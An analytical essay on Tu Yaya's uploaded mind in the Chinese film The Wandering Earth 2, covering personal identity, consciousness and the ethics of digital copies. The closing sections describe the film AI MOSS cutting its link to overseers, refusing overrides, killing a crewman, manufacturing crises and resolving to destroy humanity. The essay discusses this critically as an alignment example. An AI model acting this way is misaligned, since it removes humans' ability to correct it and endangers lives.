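# Tu Yaya's Digital Life in The Wandering Earth 2 as a Parable of Mind Uploading

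## The film and what happens to Yaya

*The Wandering Earth 2* (流浪地球2) is a Chinese science fiction film directed by Guo Fan, credited in English as Frant Gwo. It opened on 22 January 2023, the first day of the Chinese New Year. In one subplot, a computer engineer, Tu Hengyu, keeps a digital copy of his dead daughter Yaya and later loads her into the most powerful computer in the story. The subplot takes up a modest share of the almost three-hour film, but people in China have continued to use it to discuss digital copies of the dead.

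The film is a prequel to *The Wandering Earth* (2019), which takes place in 2075, when the Earth has already left its orbit. Both films are based on Liu Cixin's 2000 novella of the same name, though SFRA Review's *Review of The Wandering Earth II* (2024) notes that the adaptation is loose. According to Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth II (2023)*, the prequel took RMB4.02 billion in Chinese cinemas and ranked second that holiday season, behind Zhang Yimou's costume whodunit *Full River Red*. The prequel averages 8.3 out of 10 from 1.2 million ratings on Douban, a Chinese review site. A third film is due in two parts, the first on 6 February 2027.

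### Two plans for surviving the Sun

In the story, the Sun is expanding and will swallow the Earth in about a hundred years. The United Earth Government (UEG), which has replaced the United Nations, is considering dozens of proposals, two of which matter to the plot. The Moving Mountain Project would build 10,000 giant fusion engines on the Earth's surface to push the planet out of the solar system on a 2,500-year voyage. Engines on the Moon would push it away first so that its gravity did not interfere. The Digital Life Project would leave the planet where it is and preserve people as data.

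The Digital Life Project is a plan for mind uploading, which means recording a person's mind in enough detail to run it on a computer. Nobody has done this. The usual proposal is to scan the brain and run a program that reproduces the way it processes information. The program should then respond to the world as the person would have. *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay on the film, describes a different process in the opening minutes. A person saves a selected portion of their lived experience to a flash drive, and a supercomputer then generates the responses that this person would give to any number of new situations. With enough output, the copy becomes aware of itself. If this description is right, the computer fills in a person from a partial record, which is much less than copying a brain. The film calls the result digital life (数字生命), a human mind that exists only as a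 running program.

The UEG chooses the engines and bans the Digital Life Project. The film's voice-over briefly explains that Moving Mountain would let more people survive. Many people disagree. Zhuoyi Wang's *Governing Survival, Managing Excess* (2026) describes an early scene in which trainee astronauts arrive at a UEG base and find protesters clashing with security guards. The protesters want digital life and condemn the engines as expensive and futile.

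The opposition turns violent in 2044, when armed supporters of digital life attack the UEG's base at Libreville in Gabon, where a space elevator carries supplies to the Ark Space Station for the work on the Moon. They take over the base's drones, and some board the elevator by posing as trainees. The elevator and the station both come down. Many countries then pull out of the engine project. The American delegate to the UEG tells Zhou Zhezhi, the Chinese delegate, that 91 percent of Americans do not believe in Moving Mountain and that the US Senate is discussing a return to digital life. China finishes the test engines largely on its own. When they fire successfully, on the Moon and then in Gabon, opinion swings back, and the UEG later renames the plan the Wandering Earth Project.

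The reviewer for Cinema Escapist sees the film's three character subplots as a struggle between these two philosophies, with Moving Mountain always clearly on top. This is a fair description of the politics, but by the end of the film the engines will not start without the help of Yaya, who is a digital life.

### Two minutes at a time

Yaya and her mother die in a car crash about five years before the events of 2044. Yaya is five, according to Marina Zhang's article *Wandering Earth II* (University of Technology Sydney, 2023). Tu is working on the Digital Life Project at the time, before the ban, and he records and stores his daughter's mind. Ma Zhao, his teacher and the head of the project, takes responsibility for this.

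By 2044 Tu is an engineer at a base on the Moon, where one of the test engines is under construction. He has a 550A, an early model in the film's 550 series of quantum computers. The later 550C is designed to run the engines. The 550W, which appears near the middle of the film, is the most powerful, and its builders intend it mainly for a space station that will travel ahead of the Earth and send back warnings. The series also takes over most of the building work. A news announcer reports that in fourteen years of automated construction it has helped to build 5,321 engines and has replaced a great many industrial workers.

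On the 550A, Tu runs Yaya for two minutes at a time. Wang's article has the most detailed account of these sessions, which hardly vary. Yaya asks her father to help her with a puzzle and to braid her hair. Towards the end she starts to shiver, asks where her mother is, begs for a hug and cries. Tu's superiors know about the sessions and allow them "out of sympathy", as an exception that they can withdraw.

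Then a shipment brings the first 550C to the Moon for the engine test. Tu wants to run Yaya on it, but Ma Zhao refuses. Soon afterwards, a solar storm damages the 550C while the crew is moving it, which leaves the test without a computer. Tu offers his 550A as a replacement. In exchange, he asks Ma Zhao to let him help develop the rest of the series, because he hopes a later model can give Yaya "a complete life". Ma Zhao agrees, the test goes ahead, and Tu does not see his daughter again for fourteen years.

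Accounts of the film disagree about the source of the two-minute limit. Some attribute it to the computer. Wang calls the 550A a limited system on which Yaya "can exist for only two minutes at a time", and some plot summaries also attribute the limit to the hardware. In other accounts, the recording itself is two minutes long. *The Ignition of Species Being* describes what Tu carries on his flash drive as "the two minutes of Yaya's digital life". In Zhang's article for the University of Technology Sydney, Tu trains an AI model on Yaya's memories and gets two minutes of her consciousness from it. Other summaries describe a two-minute sample.

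None of the film's dialogue in print explains where the limit comes from, though the full dialogue ought to. *The Ignition of Species Being* transcribes a fair amount of the English subtitles, but mostly from the political scenes.

What Tu does in the story gives some support to the hardware account. He asks for the 550C as soon as it arrives, and he gives up his only means of seeing Yaya for the chance of a better machine later. This would make little sense if a better machine could only replay the same two minutes. But the same essay describes an "iteration process" in which the 550W works over Yaya's memories until she has a complete digital life, which suggests that the machine produces more than it received. Perhaps both accounts are true, and Tu has a short recording that the 550A cannot extend and the 550W can. Where the limit lies bears on whether the later Yaya is the girl who died.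 If it is in the hardware, the 550W gives more running time to a mind that Tu had already captured. If it is in the recording, the computer has extrapolated most of the later Yaya from a very small piece of her.

### The upload to 550W

The story resumes in 2058. The underground cities beneath the engines have room for only half of humanity, and most people depend on a lottery for a place. Liu Peiqiang, one of the trainees from 2044, is now married with a young son, and his wife has terminal cancer. He applies for a post on the new space station because it would secure his family places underground.

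A 550W computer interviews Liu in a small, brightly lit room with walls of one-way glass. A panel of human assessors, including Tu, watches from the dark on the other side. The computer tells Liu that his "optimal choice" is to abandon his wife and make his father-in-law the boy's guardian. Liu loses his temper and tries to throw a chair, but it is bolted to the floor. The provocation is a deliberate stress test, and each candidate gets their own. Before the interview ends, Liu faces the assessors he cannot see and tells them that all he wants is for his family to live. Tu looks troubled, and a flashback shows the car crash. In Wang's reading, Tu leaves the interview having noticed what else such a computer could do.

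He comes back at night, locks himself in with the 550W and starts to upload Yaya from the flash drive. He has calculated that the machine needs 87 seconds. Ma Zhao and the security guards reach him and struggle with him, but the upload finishes.

Yaya's first moments on the new computer are unlike anything in the old sessions. She asks her father whether there are mirrors behind him. The one-way glass is repeating his reflection again and again, and she can evidently see the room he is standing in. Then the door of her own virtual room opens onto identical rooms in a seemingly endless grid. Wang takes this as a way of showing computing power on screen, with the larger machine giving Yaya more space and more time. That seems right, and it fits Tu's hope of a complete life for her, though it is a rather bleak image of such a life because every room is the same.

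Right after the upload, the engines on the Moon overload and explode, and the Moon starts to fall towards the Earth. The connection between the upload and the explosion is part of the argument about MOSS, the name the 550W later takes. The guards arrest Tu, and he goes to prison for breaking the ban.

### The Beijing server

To deal with the falling Moon, the UEG plans to have crews carry the world's nuclear weapons there and use them to break it apart. The Earth's engines, about 7,000 of which now exist, will then push the planet clear of the debris. The engines have to fire together, because an uneven push could tear the Earth apart. But their control network is unfinished, and the only substitute is the old Internet, which the authorities shut down years ago. To bring it back, teams must restart three root servers, the machines at the top of the Internet's system of addresses. They are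 in Tokyo, Beijing and Dulles in the United States.

Ma Zhao leads the Beijing team and needs Tu, who is still in prison because the government jailed him for running a digital life. Ma has a copy of Yaya and uses this digital life to win Tu's help for the government. Wang sees a pattern in which the authorities forbid Tu's work when he does it privately, then requisition it when they have no alternative.

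The Beijing data centre is under water. While the team is inside, debris from the Moon strikes the building, water pours in, and Ma Zhao drowns. Tu is left with the server and very little time. Reconnecting the network requires a key of 30,000 random numbers, far more than a person could memorise, but Yaya can remember them all. As the room floods, Tu shows her the key and tells her to remember it, his last act in the physical world apart from uploading himself.

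Accounts also differ about that upload. Wang describes a transfer that Tu triggers as he drowns, so that his consciousness can enter the space where Yaya is. In some plot summaries, he instead sends a copy of his mind that he recorded earlier. His body drowns in both versions, but a transfer suggests that Tu himself goes into the computer, while a stored copy suggests that he dies and a recording of him starts up elsewhere.

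Meanwhile, the nuclear half of the plan has nearly failed. The weapons come from many countries and many decades, and nobody can break all the launch codes in time, so 300 astronauts over the age of fifty volunteer to stay on the Moon and set the warheads off by hand. The monitors in the command centre show the Beijing team as lost. Zhou Zhezhi refuses to delay the engines, and when the countdown ends he orders ignition and declares, "Our people will definitely accomplish the mission."

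By then Tu and Yaya are both digital, and Tu has arrived in Yaya's room. He keeps her to the task while she recites the numbers, and they give the final confirmation together. The Beijing server comes back, the engines fire, and the Earth moves out of the path of the debris and sets off towards Jupiter. This is an odd role for a child who, on the 550A, could not get past a puzzle and a braid. Her father spent fourteen years trying to give her more time, and her first task once she has it is to recite numbers from memory in an emergency.

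In a mid-credits scene, the 550W, which now calls itself MOSS (550W upside down), speaks to Tu's digital self, which now exists in many copies. MOSS tells him that it caused the film's crises and that more will follow.

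## Whether the digital Yaya is a person, and whether she is Yaya

Tu treats the child in his computer as his daughter, but he could be wrong in two ways. The program might feel nothing, in which case there is no child, or it might be conscious but not be the girl who died in the crash. Whether she is Yaya doesn't settle what he owes her, because a conscious child who is not Yaya would still be a child he brought into existence.

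### Is anyone there?

Being conscious, in the sense that matters for Yaya, means having experiences, such as feeling cold. A flash drive presumably has none. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Mind Uploading* (2014, excerpted from a longer 2010 paper) that nobody has a "consciousness meter", so people must rely largely on behaviour.

Yaya's behaviour is fairly good evidence that she is a person. She cries for her mother on the 550A, and on the 550W she asks about the reflections behind her father, a question that could hardly have come from an old recording. But perhaps an engineer could build a program that did all this and experienced nothing.

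The film cannot settle whether the digital Yaya is a person, because a real girl plays her either way. The actor would shiver and cry in the same way if the script treated Yaya as an empty imitation. The scenes inside Yaya's room come closest to an answer, since the camera is in there with her, but a camera can also move through a video game with nobody in it.

Identity is just as hard to show on film. The crash, the flash drive and the upload are relevant because they show how the digital Yaya came about. But a perfect copy of Yaya would also have her face and voice and want her hair braided, so these traits can't settle whether the digital Yaya is Yaya. The film can show that Tu's superiors tolerate the sessions and that the government later needs her memory, but viewers have to judge whether they treat her as they ought to.

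Chalmers thinks an upload could be conscious. He leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. He imagines tiny robots replacing a brain one neuron at a time, each with a component that responds to every input just as the neuron did, so the patient behaves normally throughout. If consciousness disappears along the way, it might go all at once, so that a single neuron makes the difference between a full mental life and none. Or it might fade, so that someone with hardly any experience left keeps insisting that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays.

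Even if he is right, his claim applies only to an upload that reproduces the workings of the whole brain. Tu's recording may hold much less. If it is a selection of memories, as *The Ignition of Species Being* describes digital life, then the 550W itself supplies much of any mind that runs on it.

### What would make her Yaya

Even if the digital Yaya is conscious, she could be exactly like Yaya without being Yaya. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. They are still two people, because either could die while the other lived. Likeness therefore does not guarantee personal identity, which is what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

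Many philosophers think that psychological continuity makes a later person the same person as you. On this view, a later person is you if your memories, intentions and character lead on to theirs, directly or through a chain of overlapping links, and if the links have the right kind of cause. Derek Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an abridged part of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), calls this relation R. Since nobody can be two people, the view also needs the condition that only one later person stands in relation R to you.

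Parfit tests this view with a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth while another machine builds a replica on Mars. Many readers of science fiction regard this as a fast way to travel. In a second version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, and he has a few days to live. By video link, the replica promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. The two men are plainly different people, and it is natural to think that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death.

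Parfit denies this. He imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. If only one transplant succeeded, he would survive, as people do after losing half their brain to a stroke. If both succeeded, he could not be both resulting people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other, so the best description is that he would be neither. Yet his relation to each of them would have everything that ordinary survival has. He asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He concludes that relation R is what matters and that identity matters little or not at all. Asking which man is really him is like asking whether the French Socialist Party survived its split in 1881, because once you know what happened to the members, there is nothing more to find out.

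Chalmers is less sure. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, there is a BioDave and a DigiDave, and BioDave naturally seems to be Dave. It is then hard to see why destroying the brain would make DigiDave Dave. But if engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, no single month seems to turn him into someone else, so the fully digital Dave at the end should still be Dave. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He instinctively leans towards thinking they could survive the sudden, destructive kind too, but he would hesitate before undergoing it.

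Animalists hold that a person is a living human animal and lasts only as long as that animal does. Eric Olson's *An Argument for Animalism* (2003) argues that denying this leaves only awkward options. A human animal with a working brain is sitting in your chair. If you are not that animal, then either it does not exist, or it cannot think, or there is a thinker in your chair besides you. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) concludes that, if animalism is true, nobody can outlive their body by uploading. Animalists also have to accept that if surgeons moved your brain to another body and kept the old one alive, you would be the body without the brain, which most people find very hard to believe.

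Philosophers disagree about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. Asked about Parfit's machine, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death.

### Four cases from the film

The table applies these views to Yaya and Tu, on the assumption that the digital versions are conscious.

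| Case | Psychological continuity, one successor only | Parfit on what matters | The living body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaya reset every two minutes | Not Yaya, because each session is a separate branch | Each session preserves most of it, but nothing new lasts | Yaya died in the crash |
| Yaya running on without a reset | Yaya, if the recording is full enough and no other copy runs | Preserved as far as the recording goes | Yaya died in the crash |
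| Tu copied as he drowns | Tu, if the copy wakes only after his body dies | About as good as survival | Tu drowned |
| The many copies of Tu | None of them is Tu | Each copy has it | Tu drowned |

The sessions on the 550A hardly vary, so each one seems to start from the same stored state and leave no memory behind. If so, each session's Yaya descends directly from the girl in the recording, not from the Yaya of the session before. Under a rule that a person survives only if she has exactly one successor, the Yaya of the first session could be the dead girl only if Tu never runs a second one. Parfit has a similar example, in which the replica on Mars stops being the traveller because scientists near Jupiter have made another, although nobody on Mars notices any change. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that whether someone is me cannot depend on what happens to other people, and Parfit's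 answer is to stop caring about identity. On his view, the end of a session is a small loss, because only two minutes of experience vanish, as they would for someone with a brief gap in memory, and almost everything else about Yaya is there the next time.

Yaya can build up memories on the 550W, and the main doubt is how much of the original girl was uploaded. Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for making an upload from records such as videos, scans and other people's testimony. He asks whether an Einstein rebuilt in this way would be Einstein waking from a long coma or only a copy. Yaya may be such a case, and her upload was certainly not gradual, so his best argument for survival does not cover her. Zeng and Ang (2024), in *From "Homo sapiens" to "Digital Beings"*, distinguish a consciousness rebuilt from uploaded memories from an AI program with a consciousness of its own.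 Yaya is meant to be the first kind, but the more the 550W had to fill in, the closer she would be to the second. If anyone ran the copy that Ma Zhao brings to Tu alongside the Yaya on the 550W, there would be two successors, and by the one-successor rule neither would be Yaya.

If the digital Tu wakes while the original is still drowning, his case is the Branch-Line Case with a much shorter branch. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards. On that view, the drowning man is Tu and the digital one is somebody else, but if the man's heart stops just before the copy wakes, the digital one is Tu. It is hard to believe that survival could depend on a few minutes' difference in timing. If Tu sent an earlier recording, the digital Tu would have no memory of the flood. But the digital Tu knows enough to keep Yaya at her task, which fits a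 last-minute transfer better, unless she told him.

The many copies of Tu in the mid-credits scene most resemble Parfit's case of a divided brain, except that there are more than two. Parfit also imagines splitting his own mind for ten minutes in a physics exam, doing a different calculation in each half and then reuniting them, and he thinks he would still be one person. So if the copies of Tu can merge again, they might be one man with a divided mind, but if they stay apart, they are many men with the same past. Parfit admits that division can make life worse, since two successors cannot both have the undivided attention of the woman he loves. The copies of Tu would have the same problem, since presumably they all want to be with Yaya.

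### Wang Huaping's dilemma

All this assumes that an upload is conscious. Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, objects to that assumption in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026). Wang does not discuss the film, but the argument applies to it directly. Wang argues that if an upload has no consciousness, its continued existence means nothing, and if it is conscious, that consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me".

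The premise behind this is that consciousness is a kind of mortal computation. Ordinary software is immortal because it can move to any machine that follows the same rules, and so outlive each one. A mortal computation has learned to work with the peculiarities of one physical object, so its settings are useless anywhere else and it ends when the object breaks down. Wang Huaping thinks that brains work like this, and matches three features of mortal computation to consciousness. Mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy, and the brain's energy use drops sharply in deep anaesthesia and coma. It is specific to one system, as an experience always belongs to one subject. It also wears out, as consciousness does in degenerative disease.

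By this standard, the digital Yaya is not conscious. She fits on a flash drive and runs on two models of computer, so she is immortal software, and her crying is only output. The 550W could conceivably develop a consciousness bound to its own circuits, but that consciousness would belong to the 550W, not to Yaya.

Wang Huaping also rejects the neuron-by-neuron operation. A silicon part might match a neuron's signals for a while, but the neuron also depends on its chemistry, the cells around it and the blood supply, and no substitute could keep up the same regulation for long. Each replacement therefore removes a little of what kept the original consciousness going. Wang Huaping argues that people survive the daily death of neurons because a living brain absorbs these changes through its own self-repair, whereas an engineer replaces the mechanism from outside.

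A functionalist can reply that if chemistry and blood vessels matter, the upload should include them. Chalmers allows for this, since his perfect upload copies any relevant non-neural parts. Computers also use energy and wear out, so these features of brains do not show that consciousness needs a brain. Nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, so Chalmers sees no principled reason to favour them over silicon. But he seems to me too quick to assume that perfect substitutes are possible, since Wang Huaping's strongest claim is that the laws of nature rule them out.

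The other half of the dilemma, that a conscious upload would be someone else, does not depend on mortal computation. Chalmers's twin already makes it plausible. Parfit could accept it and ask why it is so bad, since relation R may still hold. It is worst for people who upload themselves to escape death. Tu wants a life for his daughter. If the child on the 550W is conscious but is not Yaya, he has failed to save Yaya and is now responsible for another child.

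### Restarting a frightened child

If the Yaya on the 550A is conscious, every session ends with a small girl who is cold and frightened and cannot find her mother. Tu knows this is coming each time he starts her. She will not remember it, so she does not dread the next session, but the fear is still real while it lasts, just as a dentist who drills without anaesthetic still hurts the patient even if he wipes the patient's memory afterward.

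Tu can be partly defended. Yaya spends much of the two minutes on a puzzle and her hair, with her father there, and the only alternative on the 550A is no time at all. A parent might think a short happy spell is worth a bad end. This defense would be easier to accept if he stopped each session before she began to shiver, as he presumably could. The repetition is also mostly for his benefit, since Yaya cannot tell the hundredth session from the first. And he can't easily claim to doubt that she feels anything, because he wants her to have a complete life.

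A five-year-old cannot consent to being recorded or run as a digital copy. Normally a parent would decide for her, but her father is the engineer who made the recording and, in his grief, wants to run it, so he is badly placed to consider only her interests. So is Ma Zhao, who later uses a copy of her to win Tu's help. Asking Yaya herself would be pointless on the 550A, because any refusal would be lost when the session ended. On the 550W she could at least remember her answer, but in the flooding server room Tu tells her to memorise the key without asking what she wants.

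The law might not help her either. In *从死后即焚到数字永生* (2024), an article on what should happen to people's data after they die, Zhang Fuli notes that there is no agreement on whether a "digital self" can have the rights of a person. Chalmers thinks DigiDave "presumably has some rights", though not a right to Dave's possessions or friends. It makes sense to divide Yaya's rights the same way, since she may have to be Tu's daughter to inherit from him, but her claim not to be frightened depends only on whether she can feel fear.

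To have "a complete life", Yaya would need more than extra running time. She would need company, since the endless rooms seem to be empty until Tu arrives, and some protection from people who could switch her off. She would also have to grow up. Nobody recorded a ten-year-old Yaya, so the 550W would have to work out what she might have become. The alternative is to keep her at five for ever. Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* describes the hope that an inorganic person would escape disease and exhaustion, and Yaya might escape both. But Wang Huaping argues that consciousness is precious because nobody can freeze it, and a child who never gets older does not have a complete life.

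### People who prove it by working

In *Governing Survival, Managing Excess*, Zhuoyi Wang sets aside whether digital life is human and examines who counts as "people" in the film's world. Wang argues that institutions grant this status and that people prove it through work. This fits the human characters well, since Liu Peiqiang's post would exempt his son and one guardian from the lottery.

It fits Yaya only in part. The government does come to depend on a digital life that it has banned. Zhuoyi Wang thinks Zhou Zhezhi's remark that "our people" will accomplish the mission both expresses confidence in the team and covers for two digital workers whom the government cannot acknowledge. That may be right, but Zhou may simply mean the humans he sent to Beijing. The writers' effort to make Yaya necessary is better evidence. A list of 30,000 numbers would fit easily on the flash drive that once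 held her, so they seem to have wanted a child to do a job that a text file could have done.

The sessions on the Moon are harder to reconcile with the argument. Tu's superiors allow the sessions out of sympathy, probably for Tu, years before Yaya is of any use to them. Her work in Beijing doesn't make her legal either. Zhuoyi Wang concedes that the government must still decide whether to reward, punish or forget the labour it relied on. So Yaya's work makes her useful without making her one of the people. If she is conscious, she had a claim to decent treatment from her first two minutes on the 550A, long before anyone needed her help.

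## MOSS and its use of the upload

MOSS first appears in the 2019 film, where it runs the space station that travels ahead of the Earth, and it decides to leave the planet behind. *Not All Who Wander* (Sorg and Pearce, 2019) compares it to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, GERTY in *Moon*, and the ship's robot in *WALL-E*. The prequel shows the same computer earlier, as the 550W, but doesn't make clear when it began to act on its own or what Yaya had to do with that.

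### What MOSS does in the two films

In 2075, as the Earth passes Jupiter, a spike in Jupiter's gravity disables many of the engines and puts the two planets on a collision course. MOSS declares the Wandering Earth Project a failure and starts the Helios plan. The station will fly on alone with embryos, seeds, DNA maps and digital archives to restart civilisation elsewhere, leaving everyone on Earth to die.

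MOSS puts Liu Peiqiang into hibernation on the station, but he breaks out. Its automated defences kill his Russian colleague Makarov during a spacewalk. MOSS has judged that Earth cannot be saved, so it refuses Liu's attempts to override the plan and cuts the station's link to the UEG so that he cannot appeal. Liu disables MOSS with a fire, restores the link, gets the UEG's permission and flies the station into the jet of an Earth engine. He dies, but the jet ignites the mixed gases of Earth and Jupiter, and the explosion pushes Earth clear.

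The prequel's main scene with the computer is Liu's job interview, seventeen years earlier. The 550W sits high above him. It sets the pace and makes him answer in explicit statements, without metaphor or hints. It calls his record "impeccable" and then turns to his motives. Liu wants his wife to be the guardian who goes underground with their son. Because she is dying, the "optimal choice" would give her place to his father-in-law, which enrages Liu.

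A stress test is weak evidence of what MOSS wanted, and the answer isn't peculiar to machines. Zhuoyi Wang points out that Liu's wife, Han Duoduo, later tells him much the same thing: if he gets the post, her father should take the boy underground, because her own place would be "wasted".

The prequel also hints that the computer is watching long before the interview. A red camera eye fills the screen in the first and last shots, according to *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, a viewer's review on Peliplat. *The Ignition of Species Being*, the Marxist essay on the film, sets the first shot in 2044, when the eye scans the wasteland at Libreville. Captions announce disasters as settled facts before they happen. Just after Liu asks his trainer whether the solar crisis is real, a caption reads "The Solar Helium Flash in 34 years", which means 2078. Early in 2058, a Chinese optics laboratory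 receives an unexplained warning, 205807, which refers to July 2058, the month of the lunar disaster.

In the mid-credits scene, MOSS makes its confession about the crises and then concludes, in Peliplat's English version, "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you." MOSS also says it acted to overcome humanity's "obsession with history, the present, and the future". This wording comes from one reviewer, has a gap in the middle, and may not match the official subtitles. The Chinese line matters because "destroy you" could mean killing everyone or ending life in human bodies and keeping people as data.

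The reviewer's own interpretation combines the two, with MOSS calculating that digital life is far more likely to succeed than the engines, so it must kill everyone and stop the project to save humanity. This reading is possible, but the quoted words do not mention digital life. The reviewer also connects the line with the interview, arguing that the machine gives the same advice if humanity takes the place of Liu's wife. The comparison is good, except that humanity, unlike Han Duoduo, does not get to decide for itself.

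### What Yaya's upload did

There are three explanations of Yaya's part in this: she woke MOSS, MOSS let Tu upload her because it needed his work, or the upload broke the lunar engines by accident. The critics do not cite any statement by Guo Fan or his co-writers about which they intended.

According to some plot summaries, the 550W becomes sentient by analysing Yaya. This fits the scenes set in 2058 fairly well. At the interview the computer behaves like a testing instrument. Tu then gives it a human mind to work on, and by the mid-credits scene it has a name and has passed judgement on humanity. This reading would also explain why the film connects the story of a dead child to one about a dangerous computer.

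The red eye appears at Libreville fourteen years before the upload, which is a problem for the idea that uploading Yaya woke MOSS. MOSS also claims a part in the crises of 2044, when the 550W did not yet exist. One possible explanation is that MOSS woke in 2058 and can somehow act on the past. The captions and the laboratory's warning suggest that time does not run in one direction for it, and at least one plot summary gives this explanation of the scene. Another possible explanation, which the critics do not discuss, is that Yaya woke an earlier machine. Tu was already running her on his 550A in 2044, and he then provided that computer for the engine test. But nothing connects his 550A to the cameras at Libreville.

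An older version of the story does not include Yaya. It appears in a timeline for the first film on Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia. In that timeline, a group of scientists who want to escape by spaceship lose the argument over the engines and continue their work in secret. In 2038 their program, MOSS Origin, passes the Turing test, meaning people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. The first engines are running by 2039, but in the prequel characters are still testing engines in 2044. The prequel evidently does not follow the timeline, so the timeline cannot establish what Yaya did. It does suggest that MOSS's origin was open to revision when the writers created Yaya.

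Zhuoyi Wang suggests, though only as one way to read the film, that the machine may have been in charge all along. In this reading, MOSS and the 550 series foresee problems and change what people can do about them. The system then tacitly allows Tu's secret work on Yaya as a kind of experiment, because it may solve a problem that the system cannot solve any other way.

The scenes of 2044 and the interview both support this explanation. The 550W's questioning drives Liu to say he only wants his family to live, and these words send Tu back to the room that night. If MOSS wanted the upload, this was a very effective way to prompt Tu. But inferring that MOSS planned it is risky, because every candidate got a personal stress test and Tu was there only because he was an assessor. The machine also does little in the accounts of the upload itself. Tu locks the door, and the guards reach him before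 the 87 seconds are up. It is also unclear what MOSS needed, since the world's most powerful computer is very unlikely to have wanted a child to remember numbers for it.

The timing supports the accident theory, and one plot summary says that the upload caused the explosion. *The Ignition of Species Being* is less definite, saying that giving Yaya digital life "somehow" starts the crisis. Perhaps the upload took up computing power that the engines needed. But the accounts disagree about whether the computer had any connection to the Moon. One summary describes the 550W in the interview room as offline, while the essay says it organises all the 550 computers on Earth and in orbit. If it was offline, a simple overload in Beijing could not have reached the engines. An accident also would not explain the laboratory's warning, which shows that somebody knew months earlier that July would matter.

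The explanation in which MOSS was already active is probably the best of the three because it covers the most scenes, but much of the support for it comes from MOSS, which is hardly reliable. The explanations can also overlap. MOSS might have guided events since 2044 and still have learned something from Yaya, or it might have woken during the upload and blown up the engines as its first act. The choice of explanation greatly affects how much Tu is to blame. If the upload caused the disaster by accident, he nearly killed everyone on Earth for his daughter's sake, but if MOSS planned it, he broke the law and gave MOSS an opportunity that it might have found elsewhere.

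### Crises that make people cooperate

*The Ignition of Species Being* offers a motive for MOSS. The title refers to Marx's idea that people come to recognise that they work for one another, not for a god or a ruler. According to the essay, humanity's main danger is internal conflict, which people put aside only when something outside threatens them all. MOSS has learned this from history, so it creates one external crisis after another. On this view, a quiet voyage of 2,500 years would be more dangerous than an eventful one. MOSS also has to hide its actions, because the 300 astronauts who die on the Moon must believe they are dying for other people.

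UNSW's *What the sci-fi blockbuster Wandering Earth II can teach us* (2023), by Yimin Xu and Guangyi Pan, gives a similar account, in which an AI whose goal is human survival pushes the Earth to the brink to test whether people will unite. But if MOSS is testing people, it can let them fail, whereas if it wants to produce cooperation, it should make sure they succeed.

The lunar disaster fits either motive. Countries hand over their nuclear weapons, and older astronauts from one nation after another volunteer to die. The essay mentions in a footnote that, according to a subtitle, the 550W "has been connected to the decrypter", yet breaking the launch codes would still take another 714 hours. The essay only calls it strange that the work falls to humans. If MOSS wanted the volunteers to sacrifice themselves, it had a good reason to be slow, but the delay could just as easily be a plot hole.

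Other events fit badly with the idea that MOSS wants people to work together. The 2044 attack makes countries abandon the engines, and they return only after a successful test. In 2075 MOSS cuts Liu's link to the UEG, and he has to destroy the machine before the UEG can authorise the flight that saves the Earth. If Peliplat's translation is roughly right, MOSS also concludes that it should destroy humanity, which contradicts that aim.

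The essay also calls the rivalry between the engines and digital life a staged opposition. Both plans rely on technology to save the species, so the quarrel between them distracts from conflicts among people, especially between classes. When the 550 series takes over the building work, the workers and their complaints drop out of the story. This is persuasive as criticism of the film. The essay attributes much of the staging to Guo Fan, because the 2019 film had already established which plan would win. Within the story, though, the plans really are different, since only one keeps people alive in their bodies, and Tu goes to prison over that difference.

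The essay goes furthest beyond the film when it suggests that the solar crisis may be fake. When Liu asks whether the crisis is real, his trainer replies, "There must be one. Otherwise, what's all this fighting for?" This sounds more like a soldier's weariness than a clue. By 2058 bursts of solar radiation are giving people cancer, including Liu's wife, which would be hard to fake. The essay also argues that only the director or MOSS could know the future events in the captions, and attributes them to MOSS. But directors often put captions in films, and a countdown to a disaster is an ordinary way to build suspense. The mid-credits scene makes the essay's guess more plausible, but it doesn't show that MOSS wrote the captions.

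### MOSS and the alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. None of these critics applies the term to MOSS, but two come close. The UNSW article objects that the AI judges actions only by their results, and contrasts this with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. The article is criticizing Chinese politics, in which it argues that officials treat individual losses as a forgivable detour on the way to a goal such as zero COVID. Peliplat argues that MOSS and humanity have the same purpose but disagree about what "optimal" means. The reviewer adds that neither side is superior, which is surprising because one side proposes to destroy the other.

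The rest of the comparison is an inference from the films. If the UEG told MOSS to preserve human civilisation, a station full of embryos and archives would meet that goal, and a server full of digital people might too, even if everyone now alive died. The people who set the goal presumably wanted to live, and may have thought this too obvious to write down. MOSS could act as it does in 2075 without hating anyone, as long as it took the goal literally and was confident that the Earth was lost.

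MOSS is partly in line with its makers, however. The UNSW article blames the AI for leaving more than half the world's population on the frozen surface, but the UEG chose the lottery, over the Chinese delegation's objections. Zhuoyi Wang calls the Helios plan an evacuation protocol, which suggests that people had prepared it in advance. A government that has already chosen to save half of humanity may find it hard to argue that MOSS should not save even fewer.

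The 2019 film is also about whether people can correct a machine. They can live with one that makes mistakes if they can overrule it. MOSS removes their means of doing so one by one, putting the crew into hibernation, refusing an override and breaking the link, until Liu has to burn it. This is probably the most useful part of the story for thinking about alignment, because being able to overrule a machine would matter whatever its goal was.

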